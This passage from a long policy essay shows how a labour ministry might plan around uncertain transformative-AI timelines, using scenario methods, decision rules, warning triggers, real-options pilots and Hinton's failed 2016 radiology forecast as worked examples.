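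The ministry can learn more from which predictions held up than from the average. The scenario's account of early 2026, when AI begins to automate coding, held up well. The authors describe the next part, about China, as more of a miss, and say their biggest predictive error was their forecast of how much the public would care about AI. They predicted the technology better than the politics, and a labour ministry depends heavily on politics. Naam also disputes part of the technical record, because AI's progress on real tasks inside OpenAI has been much slower than the scenario implies.

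Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had slipped to December 2030 by the start of 2026. In November, he wrote that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would apparently come in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His forecast has moved by years and back, but the story's text has not changed, so events can still be compared with it even when its date is in doubt.

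### Whether scenarios need probabilities

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to write, not as point estimates to optimise a plan around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would take a lot of preparation. Sarma and colleagues add that plans made for hard cases often work in easier ones, and that a bare "20% chance" doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a decision would change that chance.

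The review's human authors say they corrected invented citations and overstated claims in the drafts that language models wrote. They describe the result as a synthesis of other people's research. Since the review adds no new evidence, its advice depends on the strength of its argument.

The argument is good but incomplete, because a ministry could list dozens of plausible, serious and demanding scenarios and has only one budget. If it gave the six cases in its grid equal attention, it would spend as much time on a calm late arrival (5% likely) as on an early arrival without a shock (30% likely). Rough probabilities are enough to prevent that. Small errors in them hardly mattered in Cook's spending model, so the ministry can follow RAND in refusing to debate exact figures and still give each case a probability.

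#### Attaching questions to scenarios

Scoblic and the political scientist Philip Tetlock (2020) propose combining scenarios with forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. In a passage that Axios quotes, they argue that scenarios often give too broad a view of the future to be useful, and that forecasts often give too narrow a view. Tetlock's remedy is to ask clusters of short-term questions that each have a clear answer and together suggest which scenario is unfolding.

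*Strategic Foresight* (2021), a Treasurers Roundtable slide deck on the method, contrasts a vague question, "Will I fall in love?", with a clear one, "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?", whose answer nobody will have to argue about. CSET's *Future Indices* describes a simplified version of the method, in which the American research centre chose measures that bear on each big scenario and combined people's forecasts of them on a public forecasting site. The questions in the AI progress survey that Epoch AI analysed similarly help to track whether the world resembles the one in AI 2027.

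The ministry could ask whether junior hiring in office jobs will fall by a fifth over the next year. Suppose it thinks the chance is 60% if AI is going to arrive within five years, 30% if it will arrive in five to twenty, and 20% if later. It multiplies each by the probability of that period and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| | Within 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
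| Before the answer | 36% | 29% | 34% |
| If hiring falls by a fifth | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| If it doesn't | 23% | 33% | 44% |

The method uses clusters of questions because one answer shifts the odds a good deal but is not conclusive. A question precise enough to score usually differs slightly from the one the ministry cares about. For example, junior hiring can fall because of AI, but it also falls in recessions. A second question, about hiring in jobs that AI can't yet do, would help the ministry tell the two causes apart.

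#### When detail misleads

Critics of scenarios worry that a vivid story feels more likely than it is. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked another group for the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave a higher probability, which can't be right, because a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion.

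Every added step makes a story less likely. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Readers tend to find the longer story more likely, because each step explains the next. AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks, by its authors' count, and a table of probabilities would hardly have drawn as many. thezvi, who takes a 2027 arrival seriously, worries that some people now treat it as their baseline instead of one possibility.

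Detail is much more useful for finding faults in a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policies turn out to have serious flaws once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. If the ministry tried this with its profit tax, it would have to say which month the bill passes, who opposes it and where the profits are by then. To keep this detail from distorting its sense of what is likely, the ministry can set the probabilities before anyone writes the stories, and assign equally good writers to the early and late arrival scenarios.

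### Checking the set

Even a varied set of scenarios can fail to test a plan. The quickest check is whether the set includes a late arrival. AI 2027 does not include one, and the RAND review largely assumes that current trends in AI will continue and does not develop a case in which progress stalls. Korinek's set is better in this respect because it includes both a twenty-year case and one in which AI behaves like earlier technologies.

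The set also needs a shock that changes the order of events. A recession, for example, has to arrive before something the plan relies on, such as the pension reform, so that the ministry finds out what it would do without the reform. Adding a recession to the background of every scenario isn't enough. Shell's three simulations met this requirement because the same oil shock did different damage at different points in the business cycle.

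Finally, at least one scenario should be unwelcome to the people who commissioned the set. Shell's managers liked expansion, so their planners showed them a scenario in which the industry had almost stopped growing. If officials are proud of the new qualification, they need to read about a class that graduates after the profession has stopped hiring. Those who have spent years preparing for AI need a scenario in which most people still go to work in 2040 and a minister asks what the preparation was for.

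## Deciding what to commit now and what to leave to later signals

The ministry's scenarios show how each policy would do if transformative AI came early, late or after a recession. The ministry still has to choose among the policies, and the one that does best in one scenario often does badly in another. It also has to work out which choices it must make today and which can wait until it knows more.

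### Three rules for choosing a policy

Suppose the ministry can spend its budget for office workers on the long qualification, spend it on short retraining with emergency support, or split it equally between the two. The invented figures below show how many of every 100 workers would still have a secure income when the strategy ends.

| Policy | AI early (20% chance) | AI late (80% chance) | Expected result | Largest regret |
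|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long qualification | 10 | 90 | 74 | 50 |
| Half on each | 35 | 65 | 59 | 25 |
| Short retraining and support | 60 | 40 | 44 | 50 |

A planner who wants the highest expected value chooses the long qualification.

Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved in the same future. If AI comes early, the long qualification leaves 10 workers secure when short retraining would have left 60, so its regret is 50. A planner who wants the smallest worst-case regret splits the money between the two.

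A planner can also require a minimum result in every future. If at least 40 workers must be secure whatever happens, short retraining is the only option that meets the requirement.

Each rule has a weakness. Expected value depends on the forecast, and short retraining would have the highest expected result if the chance of early arrival were above 50%. The other two rules don't use the forecast, so their results would be the same whether that chance were 1% or 99%. The minimum is also a matter of judgment, and splitting the money would pass too if it were 35 instead of 40.

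A stranger problem with the regret rule is that an option nobody wants can change the decision. Suppose a consultant proposes a scheme that would protect all 100 workers if AI came early and none if it came late. The ministry rejects it, but if the scheme stays on the list of available policies, the largest regrets of the original three become 90, 65 and 50, and the rule now selects short retraining.

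#### Acceptable results across many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a method for planning under what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the main forces work, how likely each outcome is, or how good or bad it would be. Planning for transformative AI involves all three problems.

A robust strategy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the different values of the people involved. To find one, people use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a strategy with one guess about how the world works. People suggest a strategy that looks promising, the computer searches for futures in which it fails, and people use those failures to improve it.

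Lempert and colleagues looked for a robust strategy for managing economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, and found that no fixed strategy qualified. Strategies that could change along the way did better, although even the one they settled on, called Safety Valve, did badly in some futures.

The ministry can copy the search for failures without generating a million scenarios. It can also use probabilities in a less demanding way, by asking how likely early arrival would have to be before it would choose differently. In the table, that threshold is 50%, so officials who put the chance at 15% and 35% can agree on the long qualification without settling their argument about the date.

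The ministry has good reason to plan most of its budget by expected value, since it has a rough forecast and should use it. Securing a minimum makes more sense where a shortfall would be intolerable, such as in paying this month's pensions.

#### Ord's objection to minimising regret

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that people give too much weight to the regret they expect to feel. He would feel awful if transformative AI arrived while a publisher was typesetting his next book, but he doesn't think the chance of feeling like a "chump" is a good reason to turn down a project with high expected value.

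His objection is stronger against this feeling than against the formal rule. Suppose a book is worth 10 if it comes out before AI and nothing otherwise, while a quick project is worth 1 in either case. If there is a 20% chance that AI comes first, the book has an expected value of 8, compared with 1 for the quick project. The formal rule also favours the book, because its maximum regret is 1, compared with 9 for the quick project. People who avoid the book for fear of wasting the work overlook how much they would regret not writing it if AI came later.

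In a reply to Ord that the interviewer reads out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt still thinks most people should focus on early arrival. One of his reasons is that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late. Where that is true, the work is robust in Lempert's sense. Ord agrees with most of Greenblatt's points but thinks they are less relevant to some people, such as someone who could reach a senior government post by 2035. Greenblatt's points also don't settle the ministry's choice, because short retraining protects fewer than half as many workers as the long qualification if AI comes late.

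### Plans that change with the evidence

Ord develops his volcano example in the 80,000 Hours interview. The volcano may erupt within a year, before the town could finish earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan to use at the first signs of an eruption. But the eruption may also be ten years away, and a town that prepared only to evacuate would have wasted the time it had to build the earthworks. The town should start building now and keep the evacuation plan ready.

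An adaptive plan works in the same way. The planner first commits to the work that can't wait. Next come the signposts, the measures that will show which course events are taking, and a trigger for each. Finally, the planner prepares the responses, so that staff already have the money, legal powers and instructions they need when a measure reaches its trigger. The ministry's plan might include these lines, with trigger values chosen for illustration:

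| Commit to now | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay colleges to reserve extra retraining places | Junior hiring in office jobs | Falls by a fifth in a year while hiring in other jobs holds steady | Open the extra places |
| Draft a profits tax and build the means to collect it | Payroll contributions | 5% below forecast for two quarters, with no recession | Put the tax to parliament |
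| Keep a separate copy of the pension records and practise restoring it | Results of tests of AI hacking | An AI system breaks into similar systems without help | Cut outside access and switch to the copy |

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan has the same parts. Planners are most likely to neglect the prepared response, because it takes work that may never be needed. But without it, the ministry would begin negotiating with the colleges only after learning that hiring had fallen by a fifth.

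### When waiting for a warning is worth it

Frequent reviews are only part of acting in time. Let *D* be the whole detection delay, from the first warning sign to the decision to act. With *W* for the length of the warning and *L* for the lead time, as before, the response is ready in time only if

W > D + L

With two years' warning and a review every six months, the ministry had six months to spare when it expanded its retraining service. If the labour statistics also come out three months late and ministers take two months to decide, only one month is left. That month would be lost too if the ministry's economists spent a quarter arguing over whether AI or a recession had caused the fall in hiring. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

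Since nobody knows how much warning there will be, the ministry has to compare the cost of preparing now with the risk of waiting. Suppose preparing costs 1, being unprepared when transformative AI arrives causes a loss of 20, and the chance of it arriving during the period is 20%. Preparing now costs 1 whether or not it arrives, while doing nothing loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.

If the ministry waits for a warning, it pays only if AI arrives. When the warning comes in time, it pays 1 to prepare, and when it comes too late, it pays 20. If half of warnings come too late, the expected cost of waiting is

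0.2 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.1

so the ministry should prepare now. If only a fifth come too late, the expected cost is

0.2 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.96

and waiting narrowly wins. The two choices cost the same when about 21% of warnings come too late. The more likely AI is to arrive in the period, the more reliable the warnings have to be:

| Chance that AI arrives in the period | Waiting is cheaper if the share of late warnings is below |
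|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 36% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |

The 36% row matches the chance of arrival within five years in the two-rate example. A ministry that accepted that forecast could rely on warnings only if more than nine in ten came in time.

#### False alarms

The 0.96 figure holds only if the ministry never gets a warning when AI isn't coming. Each false alarm would make it pay 1 for nothing. If the chance of a false alarm when AI isn't coming is more than 5%, preparing now is cheaper again.

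It would be a mistake to respond by making the trigger very strict, though. Suppose a more sensitive trigger cuts the share of late warnings from 20% to 10% but gives a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where AI doesn't arrive. The expected cost is then

0.2 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.74

which is lower than the cost of preparing now or waiting for the stricter trigger. Being unprepared costs twenty times as much as preparing, so the ministry can afford a good many false alarms. It does need to tell parliament this beforehand, because otherwise the first one may discredit the whole system.

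#### Paying for a shorter lead time

The ministry can also do part of the work now so that it can finish faster later. Suppose it spends 0.3 on drafting laws and signing contracts, which leaves 0.7 to spend if a warning comes. Because the remaining work is quicker, only 10% of warnings come too late instead of 50%. With no false alarms, the expected cost is

0.3 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.83

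The ministry started with a choice between preparing fully now, at a cost of 1, and waiting, at a cost of 2.1. A partial start costs less than either, but only if the early spending shortens the lead time. Another study of AI and the labour market probably wouldn't shorten it.

#### How much the assumed harm matters

All these results depend on the assumption that being unprepared would cost 20. If the ministry assumed a cost of 200, it would have to prepare now if about 2% or more of warnings came too late. Sarma and colleagues caution that such comparisons can justify almost any precautionary spending if the assumed catastrophe is large enough.

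The damage from acting too early is harder to see than the damage from acting too late. If AI causes a disaster, people will know who failed to prepare. But nobody can count the research that hasty regulation prevented, or the small firms that never started because they couldn't afford to comply. The ministry should therefore record where its estimate of the harm from AI came from, and check whether a figure half as large would change the decision.

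### Which policies depend on the date

The RAND review separates policies that are worth having whenever transformative AI arrives from policies that make sense only under certain assumptions about the date. For a government, the first group includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for working with other countries. These remain useful even if developers adopt a completely different approach to AI.

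Governments that adopt strict safety rules soon are assuming that transformative AI will arrive early, while those that take a wait-and-see approach to jobs are assuming it will arrive late. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to state such assumptions openly and set conditions for reviewing the policies that rest on them.

The review also refines its advice that security measures should follow capability and labour policy should follow observed economic effects. Security measures should assume the earlier plausible dates, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building testing capacity too early. Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecast. Such programmes take years to mature, and a government that stopped and restarted them with every new forecast would waste much of the money.

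The ministry can wait for observed effects on jobs before paying out support to workers, but only if the government has already created the programmes that provide it. Better unemployment insurance, places on retraining programmes, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years to legislate and set up. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining may not be enough after a fast change, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

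#### The caution about tripwires

A tripwire is a trigger that sets off a response automatically. In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise against relying on tripwires for AI. AI systems have already passed professional exams, reached the top of benchmarks that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and spread rapidly among consumers, and none of these milestones caused a dramatic change in policy. The review gives three reasons for this: thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could fully foresee.

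The MMLU benchmark, introduced in 2020 to test expert-level knowledge of 57 subjects, shows the difficulty. GPT-3 scored about 43% at the time, compared with about 90% for human experts. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. If the ministry had chosen 85% as the sign that AI was about to replace office workers, it would have issued a warning in 2023, but in early 2026 the RAND review still found no effect of AI in aggregate economic statistics. Developers can also aim for a high score on a well-known test, so its results become less informative once people rely on them.

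But this history is weak evidence against tripwires. The RAND review doesn't report that any government had committed in advance to respond to these milestones, so the history mainly shows that governments don't change course just because an AI result is impressive. A government that had already approved the money and written the instructions might have acted differently.

The review recommends clear triggers for reconsidering a plan. For example, planners would revise their assumptions about late arrival if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it had substantially automated more than half of AI research. These triggers only prompt planners to reconsider, so a false alarm would waste a few meetings. The ministry could use this kind of trigger for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, and keep automatic responses for cheap, reversible steps such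 as opening reserved retraining places. It would also need someone outside the AI companies to check the figures, and METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic suggests this could be difficult.

### Two company thresholds in 2026

AI companies have written triggers into their own safety rules, and two of them show what can happen to a threshold when it becomes expensive to meet.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

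There is a reasonable case for the change, since a pause by one company achieves less if its rivals keep working. But the response now depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which outsiders can't easily judge. If the ministry had counted on such a pause for six more months of warning, it would have had to remove them from its plan. Anthropic did delay training its next model in November, which shows that a company can still stop without a pledge. But outsiders couldn't have planned around that delay, because the company was free not to make it.

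OpenAI's safety threshold led it to restrict a model. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version it released to customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

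In this case, the company had a response ready and used it before release. It restricted only the dangerous part of the model, which made the rule easier to keep than if it had required a complete halt. This narrow scope may be the most useful lesson for the ministry, because officials are more likely to carry out a response whose consequences they can accept.

However, the limits control who can use Astra's capabilities but can't remove those capabilities. The security incident that led OpenAI to pause some of its training also happened before either announcement. And OpenAI applied its own threshold to its own product, so the ministry would be relying on the company's judgment.

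A clear, public threshold can also give too little warning to an organisation that moves slowly. OpenAI first treated a launched model as High, the level below Critical, on 5 February, just under seven months before it placed Astra at Critical. If the ministry had made High its trigger for strengthening the pension records, then with reviews every six months it might not have noticed until early August. That would have left less than a month for the work.

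### Piloting early and committing late

Some decisions are easier to time because the ministry can try them on a small scale. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the investor Gaurav Tewari models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. The model uses real-options theory, a way of valuing the freedom to decide later. That freedom is worth most when an investment is hard to reverse and its future value is uncertain.

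The model has two dates. If the firm installs the system now, it pays the full cost and gets the benefits at once, but its system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. If it waits, it sees how much AI has improved before deciding, but learns nothing about using AI. A pilot costs a little and saves nothing right away, but the firm learns from it how to get more from AI if it installs a system later.

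Tewari's numbers are illustrative, and so are these. Suppose the ministry is considering a system for processing benefit claims that costs 15 to install and saves 10 this year. Next year's best AI would save either 10 or 30, with equal probability. A system the ministry installs today would capture only a fifth of the improvement, so its expected saving next year is 12. A pilot costs 2 and makes any later system save 20% more. Ignoring discounting, the choices are worth:

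- **Install now:** 10 − 15 + 12 = 7
- **Wait:** ½ × 0 + ½ × (30 − 15) = 7.5
- **Pilot:** ½ × 0 + ½ × (36 − 15) − 2 = 8.5

The zeros appear because the ministry wouldn't install the system if AI failed to improve. The table shows how the values change with one assumption at a time:

| Choice | Original case | More uncertainty: next year's AI saves 5 or 35 | Faster progress: it saves 15 or 35 | Easier upgrades: an early system captures half of any improvement |
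|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Pilot | 8.5 | 11.5 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

More uncertainty makes piloting and waiting more valuable because the ministry can take advantage of a good result and walk away from a bad one. Faster progress raises the value of all three choices, but installing now gains the least because it ties the ministry to today's version, an effect Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. Easier upgrades reverse this order. In this example, the ministry should install now if an early system would capture more than 35% of later improvements.

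The pilot is better than waiting only because the ministry learns something from it that it can use later, so starting small is not enough. If a contractor runs the whole pilot, the ministry's own staff may be no more capable afterward. The ministry also has to be able to stop the pilot. If closing it would be politically impossible, it is the first stage of a full commitment, and the calculation above overstates its value.

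The model fits the purchase of a computer system better than the ministry's larger problem. It assumes that the firm can safely wait until the second date and loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime. The ministry could also be left short of money for pensions if AI cut payroll contributions before it had another way to fund them. It can still apply the idea to parts of its strategy. For example, it could test the collection of a profits tax on a few hundred large firms at a very low rate, and learn what goes wrong before it depends on the money.

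### Resilience without an arrival date

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether governments need to plan around an arrival date. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations and laws take time to adapt. They also think experts disagree too deeply about AI's catastrophic risks for policymakers to rely on estimates of their probability. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to harm from many sources, through measures such as better defences against hacking, reporting of AI incidents, and more technical expertise in government.

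The ministry can justify much of this without mentioning AI. Suppose that a better system of unemployment benefits costs 1 and would save 3 in a recession. If recessions occur at a rate of 10% a year, there is a 39% chance of at least one in five years, so the expected saving is about 1.2, which is more than the system costs. Any help it gives after an AI breakthrough is an additional benefit. Ministers can therefore vote for it for the same reason whether they expect transformative AI in 2028 or 2060.

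The same approach helps in judging alarming results. A model that breaks into a test system has shown technical ability, but the damage it could do also depends on how well real systems resist it. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. A ministry with well-protected pension records has less reason to worry about exactly when the next model will cross a threshold.

But some preparations are useful only if people begin them before a fast change, and a ministry that chose only immediately useful measures would leave many of them out. One is the profits tax, which does little for the ministry while wages still fund pensions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gives the larger example of a treaty to delay superintelligence, which governments may one day be willing to agree. If diplomats have laid no groundwork by then, and nobody has started on a safer way to build AI, leaders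 may see only a choice between accepting the risk and giving up the benefits for good, and might decide against a delay.

How much this matters depends on the speed of change, the point on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with people who expect a sudden breakthrough. If AI's effects take decades to spread, the ministry can strengthen its general defences and add a profits tax when contributions start to fall, but if they take two years, it needs to have the tax law drafted beforehand.

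General defences also take time to build. Suppose the ministry wants to double its reserve fund, which would help in a recession and perhaps after a breakthrough. In the two-rate example, spreading the payments over ten years leaves a 52% chance that AI arrives before the fund reaches its target. Spreading them over five years lowers the chance to 36% but doubles the yearly payments. The ministry can decide to build a larger reserve without forecasting when AI will arrive, but it needs some view of the date to choose between five years and ten.

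## What goes wrong when an unknown date is treated as known

Budgets and work plans have a column for the year, so officials tend to ask when AI will arrive and write down the single figure they get. In the two-rate example, where the hazard rate is equally likely to be 20% or 2% a year, the median wait is 9 years and the mean is 27.5. A planner who treats either figure as the arrival date can choose the wrong project, even though both figures are correct.

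### The cost of a false date

Suppose a planner can choose between a one-year project with a payoff of 1 and a ten-year project with a payoff of 5, and both are worthless if AI arrives first. If the planner takes the median as fact, the ten-year project finishes a year too late and has no value. In reality there is a 48% chance that AI takes longer than ten years. A planner who takes the mean as fact makes a different mistake when comparing a two-year and a twenty-year project:

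| Date taken as fact | Project | Value the planner sees | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9 (median) | One year, payoff 1 | 1 (chosen) | 0.90 |
| Year 9 (median) | Ten years, payoff 5 | 0 | 2.39 |
| Year 27.5 (mean) | Two years, payoff 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| Year 27.5 (mean) | Twenty years, payoff 4 | 4 (chosen) | 1.38 |

The first planner gives up 62% of the value that was available, and the second gives up about 16%.

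A planner can be too slow even when the assumed date is the median rather than a late one. An eight-year project with a payoff of 1.5 would finish a year before the median date, so the planner would prefer it to the one-year project. But because the date is uncertain, the eight-year project is worth only 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the one-year project.

Both mistakes happen because a planner who fixes the date treats a gradual decline in the chance of finishing in time as a sudden drop. That chance falls only from 53% for an eight-year project to 48% for a ten-year one, while the planner's estimate falls from 100% to zero. The estimates are therefore most wrong for projects due close to the named year.

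Reviewing the date later recovers only some of the loss. If five years pass without transformative AI, the median further wait is 18 years, and the planner would then approve the ten-year project. But the project would finish in year 15 instead of year 10, which lowers its chance of finishing in time, as estimated today, from 48% to 40%.

### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. In the longer quotation in Inside Story, he added that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already.

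Hinton's forecast had a range, but his advice made sense only if AI arrived at the early end, or if the existing radiologists could meet demand until the late end. American radiologists often spend five or six years in specialist training, so someone who started in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022. If AI took the full ten years, hospitals would have had at least four years of work for that person.

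The United States turned out to need more radiologists than it had. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 open radiology jobs in the country in May 2026 and an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

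According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, American programmes offered 1,090 training places in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025. The number of practising radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, only slightly faster than the population. If programmes had followed Hinton's advice and admitted no trainees for five years, they would have trained about 5,450 fewer people even at the 2010 intake, equal to 14% of the number practising in 2022.

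These figures don't show whether his remark affected training. Places increased, but nobody knows how many there would have been without his remark. A Texas radiologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez worries that such predictions discourage students, but she offers no data. In a survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents reported by the company RT Medical, 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty and 57% said it had a slight or moderate influence. The answers concern AI in general, not Hinton's remark. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that the share of US diagnostic radiology places filled fell from 98.4% in 2025 to 97.6% in 2026, but a change that small could have many causes.

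#### What AI could do and what hospitals used

Hinton's forecast was more accurate about capability. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model, can detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. On that one task, AI passed radiologists about a year after his forecast, rather than five.

Hospitals moved much more slowly. By 2025, American regulators had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises Mousa's article. A model can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses it. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's talk, adds in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that many conditions have too few reliably labelled images to train a good model. The big public insurers, Medicare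 and Medicaid, also pay only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Where radiologists use AI, it helps them decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that, and the other work grew in line with a 25% larger caseload, hospitals would need

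0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80

or 80% of the radiologists they started with. Losing a fifth of the jobs would be painful for the profession, but it wouldn't be a reason to stop training people.

In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, is more critical, saying in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people making these predictions understood computer vision but not radiology.

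The case is a weak guide to other occupations. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that radiology has several unusual features and that an AI researcher's offhand remark is not an economic forecast. AI may also still replace radiologists. The head of New York's public hospitals says it could already replace many of them, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

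A hospital could now make Hinton's mistake in reverse by planning as if transformative AI won't arrive before 2055. The American College of Radiology's *Crossing the Finish Line* projects that the radiologist workforce will be 20.9% larger in 2055 than today if radiologists keep leaving at the present rate and the number of training places doesn't change. That projection is useful as one case, but the two-rate example gives a 72% chance that transformative AI arrives before then.

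### Dates that are too late

People who expected slow progress have also been wrong. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Todd's scoring of past forecasts suggested that nearly every group had underestimated it too.

Even a careful description of AI can become outdated while people are writing it. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues say AI performs well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to resist memorisation. In another, they report that a Google system scored roughly 85% in February 2026.

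Assuming a late date does the most harm when being unprepared would cause a large loss. Suppose again that the loss is 1 from preparing and 20 from being caught unprepared. A planner who takes 27.5 years as fact sees no risk in the next five years and doesn't prepare. The actual chance of arrival in that time is 36%, so the expected loss is about 7.3.

The ministry should use the benchmark record to bring forward only its dates for capability, such as the one for protecting pension records. It should look for separate evidence before changing the date when it expects contributions to fall, because benchmark scores measure capability rather than employment. Experts can expect benchmark progress too late and still expect job losses too early. In radiology, AI beat a panel of doctors on one task within about a year, but the profession was still growing years later.

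Expertise offers limited protection against either mistake. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed.

### When the named year passes

People now use Hinton's failed date for radiology to argue about work in general, but one missed date can't settle what AI will do to other jobs. CNN, for example, calls radiology the "ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers".

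Ord expects something similar to happen with AI 2027. In the Forethought essay, he writes that many media outlets reported the story as a sharp prediction, when it was meant as an illustrative scenario. He doesn't count the reports, so it is unclear how common the misreading was.

Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, but their median dates for AGI were later than the title's, at 2028 and 2031. Lifland therefore thought it more likely than not that AGI would not have arrived by the end of 2030.

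Researchers can blur the distinction too. Sarma and colleagues write that Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030, but his median at publication was a year later than the first date. They add that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical importance. That is reasonable for a twenty-year strategy, but the difference determines whether a three-year project that starts now will finish in time.

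Ord points out that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people read it as the date after which they can complain that the forecast was wrong. Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution peaked at 2028. By his own figures, someone who heard only that year would have a 73% chance of concluding that he was wrong.

How much trust should he lose if 2028 passes without such an AI? Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 5%, and the ministry trusted the two equally. Kokotajlo gave a 73% chance to what happened and the sceptic gave it 95%, so the ministry's confidence that Kokotajlo is the better guide should fall to

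0.73 / (0.73 + 0.95) ≈ 43%

from 50%. That is a small loss. People who thought he had promised AI by 2028 would stop listening to him altogether.

The year 2027 may still prove right, since the authors' group moved its forecasts back towards it in November 2026. If it does, people will probably praise the title as a precise prediction, which would be the same misreading. People may also disagree about whether a forecast has failed. One reader of the Forethought essay expects them to argue for years about whether AI has become able to take over from humanity.

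Ord thinks the damage would be greatest if AI comes late. In that case, people who work on catastrophic risks from AI may have lost much of their influence by 2035, after so many years without the changes they described. He therefore advises them to be less willing to make statements that would discredit them after a long wait. Similarly, if the ministry tells parliament that AI will arrive in 2028 and it doesn't, parliament will be less likely to listen in 2034, when the warning may be correct.

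### How forecasts change events

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can change when it arrives. If investors expect it soon, companies can raise more money and hire more researchers. A company that thinks a rival will finish in 2028 also has a reason to hurry, even if the date is wrong. A forecast that AI is far off may reduce investment or make governments complacent.

Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a plan that the whole industry shared. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace with the law.

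Nobody has measured how strong the effect is for AI. If early forecasts raised both rates in the two-rate example by a tenth, the chance of arrival within ten years would go from 52% to 54%. A warning can also delay AI by persuading companies to slow down, which makes the warning look like a bad forecast. The AI Futures Project allowed for this in its November forecasts by assuming no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who scores them in 2028 will have to check whether one took place.

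#### The charge of hype

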